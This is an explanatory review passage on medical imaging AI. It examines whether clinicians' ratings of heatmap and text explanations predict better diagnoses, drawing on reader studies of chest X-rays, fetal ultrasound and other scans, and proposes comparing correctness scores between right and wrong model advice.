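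Ud Din and colleagues report that the surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap. The 5.2-point gain from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further 0.8-point gain from the heatmap was not. The researchers still counted the trial as positive for diagnostic decisions. If the 25 scans were typical, a surgeon who copied the model's prediction every time would have scored about 88%, almost the same as the surgeons with both aids.

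The surgeons made 35 × 25 = 875 readings in each condition, so 0.8 points is a net gain of 7 correct answers. Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the changes surgeons made in response to the explanations were wrong. If the other 69% were right, roughly 18 changes (12 or 13 right and 5 or 6 wrong), or about one answer in 50, would account for the gain.

The heatmap may have had an effect even though the result was not significant. On the same rough assumptions, a study would need about 100 surgeons to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain this small. Even if the gain is real, it amounts to one more correct grade for every 125 scans.

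The trial also provides little evidence about automation bias. A model with 88% accuracy would be wrong on about three of each surgeon's 25 scans, and a heatmap could affect the surgeon's judgment on those three very differently than on the other 22.

### An emergency department

Reader studies take place away from patients, so clinicians may pay more attention to the heatmap than they would at work. Ud Din and colleagues describe a deployment by Carlile and colleagues (2020), who gave 45 physicians in an emergency department a model's predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

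This deployment does not show the heatmap's separate effect, because neither the prediction nor the heatmap changed what the physicians did. Emergency physicians also have a patient's symptoms and test results, so an X-ray model is less likely to change their minds than in a study where they have little besides the image. A heatmap in this setting can therefore do little good or harm.

By contrast, Ud Din and colleagues cite a deployment at three centres in which a model with explanations significantly improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries. They do not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

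### Understanding, as rated and as tested

Clinicians need to understand a heatmap to use it properly, and the simplest way to check whether they do is to ask them. In a review, Ud Din and colleagues report that Karagoz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 97 clinicians from several specialties about explanations for chest X-rays and obtained high ratings for understandability and trust. Ud Din and colleagues describe the explanations as Grad-CAM heatmaps in the text, but list the study under LIME and SHAP instead in their table of methods.

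Ud Din and colleagues rated this survey as one of the eight studies at low risk of bias. That rating concerns how well the researchers measured opinions. The survey did not measure diagnoses, so even 97 favourable opinions do not show whether the explanations would improve decisions.

High ratings may not show that clinicians understand the explanations. In a 2025 study that Ud Din and colleagues also rated at low risk of bias, Wysocki and colleagues asked 27 ophthalmologists to judge how well they understood six types of AI output, and tested their actual understanding. The ophthalmologists often overestimated their understanding, and their actual understanding varied considerably between the six types.

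This kind of overconfidence is plausible with heatmaps. A doctor who misreads red as a sign of disease may find a heatmap clear and give it the top score for understandability, while one who reads the color correctly may find it harder to interpret and rate it lower.

### When a well-rated explanation does harm

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) collected expert ratings of explanations and then measured how the same explanations affected other people's decisions. Three radiologists first judged whether the model's advice about each chest X-ray was correct. They also scored its explanations from 1 to 7 for correctness, meaning how much of their information was clinically accurate.

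When the advice was right, the radiologists judged how correctly the explanation accounted for it. When the advice was wrong, they instead judged how correctly the explanation pointed to signs that would be relevant to the suggested disease. A heatmap for a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia could therefore score well by marking a cloudy patch that could be mistaken for it.

Eighty-five medical students and doctors, none of them specialist radiologists, then read 80 X-rays each. They read 20 with the advice alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a sentence or two of generated text, and 20 with both. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions and chose the cases so that 30% of the advice was wrong. They divided the explanations at the median correctness score and named the four possible combinations:

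| | Explanation scored low | Explanation scored high |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Confusing: the reader may reject good advice | Convincing: the reader accepts good advice |
| Advice wrong | Revealing: the reader notices the error | Misleading: the reader accepts bad advice |

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated cases in which the explanation matched the advice (convincing or revealing) from those in which it didn't (confusing or misleading). The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the advice alone.

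| | Heatmap | Text | Heatmap and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation matches advice | About +2 points | About −1 point | +6.3 points |
| Explanation does not match advice | −4.9 points | No clear effect | −3.9 points |

The figures marked "about" come from subtracting the published differences between conditions. They are approximate, partly because the paper elsewhere gives the gain for heatmap and text as 4.3 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, some effects were no longer significant, but the gain from combining heatmap and text remained significant.

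If these results are taken at face value, a heatmap alone would have to match the advice in nearly three-quarters of cases to avoid net harm, because a mismatch does more harm than a match does good.

For heatmaps, a high correctness score was a good sign when the model's advice was right and a bad sign when it was wrong. The radiologists' scores could therefore help predict benefit, but only for someone who also knew whether the model was right.

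Text explanations seem to have made people more likely to agree with the model in general, rather than better at telling good advice from bad. When the advice was wrong, people with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than people with a heatmap. If the text for the wrong advice also had a high correctness score, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the model than with no explanation. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, people were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, because they were more willing to accept the advice anyway.

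These results may not apply to specialists. Kayser and colleagues deliberately recruited people who knew enough to question the model but still needed its help. An experienced radiologist might ignore both the heatmap and the text.

### Do ratings predict benefit?

Two experiments from 2020, neither on medical images, are early evidence that ratings don't predict benefit. Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output, and found that people's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, found that people's trust and preferences did not predict their performance on the same decision task.

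Buçinca and colleagues also found that how well people predicted the AI's answers in tests did not indicate how well they would make real decisions. This weakens Hase and Bansal's result as evidence about clinicians, because the benefit they measured was the ability to predict a model's output.

Newer medical studies make it possible to examine separately whether ratings predict which type of explanation helps, which individual explanations help, and which clinicians benefit.

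At the end of the study by Kayser and colleagues, participants ranked the four explanation conditions. Text came first, with an average rank of 1.85, followed by heatmap and text (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and the heatmap alone (3.11). Participants thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all four were equally accurate by design. They were most likely to be misled by wrong advice when it came with text, the condition they ranked highest. But they liked the combination of heatmap and text almost as much, and it worked best when the explanation matched the advice.

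The participants also rated from 1 to 7 how useful each explanation was for deciding whether the model was right. They gave higher ratings when their own answer was correct, which Kayser and colleagues take as a sign that perceived and actual usefulness are somewhat aligned. But participants also gave higher ratings when they agreed with the model, and that alone could explain much of the link between ratings and correct answers.

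For example, suppose a participant accepts 80% of the model's right advice and 30% of its wrong advice, and rates every explanation 5 after agreeing with the model and 3 after disagreeing. If 70% of the advice is right, the participant's average rating would be about 4.5 for cases answered correctly and 3.8 for cases answered incorrectly. The ratings would appear to track usefulness, even though they depended only on whether the participant agreed with the model.

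When participants accepted wrong advice, they rated explanations as more useful if the radiologists had scored them as more correct, so the explanations they found useful had probably helped to mislead them. When participants rightly rejected wrong advice, they gave higher ratings to heatmaps that the radiologists had scored as less correct. They seem to have recognised that a poor heatmap had exposed the error, so an expert's low score and a user's high score for the same heatmap could both be fair.

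The best evidence that clinicians' ratings predict benefit comes from Nicolson and colleagues. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first unaided, then with a model's estimate, then with an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted parts of the scan and showed similar parts of scans from the training data. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3.

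The last drop was not significant, and results varied widely between participants. With the explanations, six improved by up to 7.1 days and four got worse by up to 4.6 days. Those who agreed more strongly that the explanations had helped tended to have improved (a correlation of −0.74 between agreement and change in error). With ten participants, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9.

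The participants gave these ratings after using the explanations, so a hospital could not have used the ratings to predict who would benefit. Nothing the researchers knew in advance, such as a participant's age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted this either.

The correlation may also depend on the model's accuracy. Its average error was 9.4 days, much lower than the participants' own, so anything that persuaded them to follow it would usually have improved their estimates. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing the explanations and on 98% afterwards, and their error fell by 7.1 days. If the model had been less accurate than the participants, following it would have made their estimates worse, and they might still have called the explanations helpful.

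Nicolson and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, which found no correlation between how useful doctors said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. Ud Din and colleagues add that the doctors in that study did not look at the explanations more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. An explanation has to influence a decision to improve it, though influence alone doesn't show that the decision improved.

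These studies give little reason to expect that a higher average rating means a greater benefit. The positive result comes from a model that was much better than its users. The ratings failed most clearly in the X-ray study when the advice was wrong, which is when clinicians most need a heatmap to help them.

### What ratings are still good for

Ratings can reveal early that clinicians refuse to look at a heatmap, in which case it can't help them. One participant in the ultrasound study wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped displaying the model's predictions. Agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and the average error rose by 4.4 days. The ten participants' average comfort with the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice also fell, from 4.3 out of 5 at the start of the study to 3.5 at the end. A developer with an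 accurate model would want to know about reactions like these before deploying it.

Low ratings can also be a sign that clinicians cannot read a display. In the breast-cancer study by Rezaeian and colleagues, clinicians rated the more detailed explanations as harder to understand, and their diagnoses got worse. Their trust did not change, so asking about trust would not have revealed the problem. Ud Din and colleagues also describe two small studies of prostate MRI by the same research group. In one, ten radiologists rated attribution heatmaps poorly, mostly because they marked the wrong places. In the other, such heatmaps did not improve lesion detection.

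Low ratings may therefore be more informative than high ones. Clinicians are unlikely to benefit from a heatmap they can't make sense of, unless its oddness alerts them to an error. Even when they find a heatmap clear and convincing, they may misread it or accept a wrong answer because of it.

Ratings also depend on the question asked. Clinicians asked how satisfied they are can favor an explanation because it is easy or reassuring, as the participants in the X-ray study may have done when they ranked text first. To rate correctness, experts have to compare the explanation with the image. In the X-ray study, radiologists' correctness scores helped predict other people's accuracy once the researchers took into account whether the advice was right.

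This suggests a better way to use correctness scores than averaging them. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and radiologists score heatmaps produced for it by two attribution methods.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score when the model is right | 6 | 5 |
| Mean score when the model is wrong | 5 | 2 |
| Overall mean | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Difference between right and wrong | 1 | 3 |

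Method X has the higher overall mean and would rank higher in an ordinary rating study, but the results of Kayser and colleagues suggest that Method Y would help clinicians more, because its heatmaps look much worse when the model is wrong than when it is right. Researchers could use this difference to choose which methods to test in a reader study. They could then test whether Method Y's heatmap improves clinicians' decisions by comparing the prediction alone with the prediction plus the heatmap.
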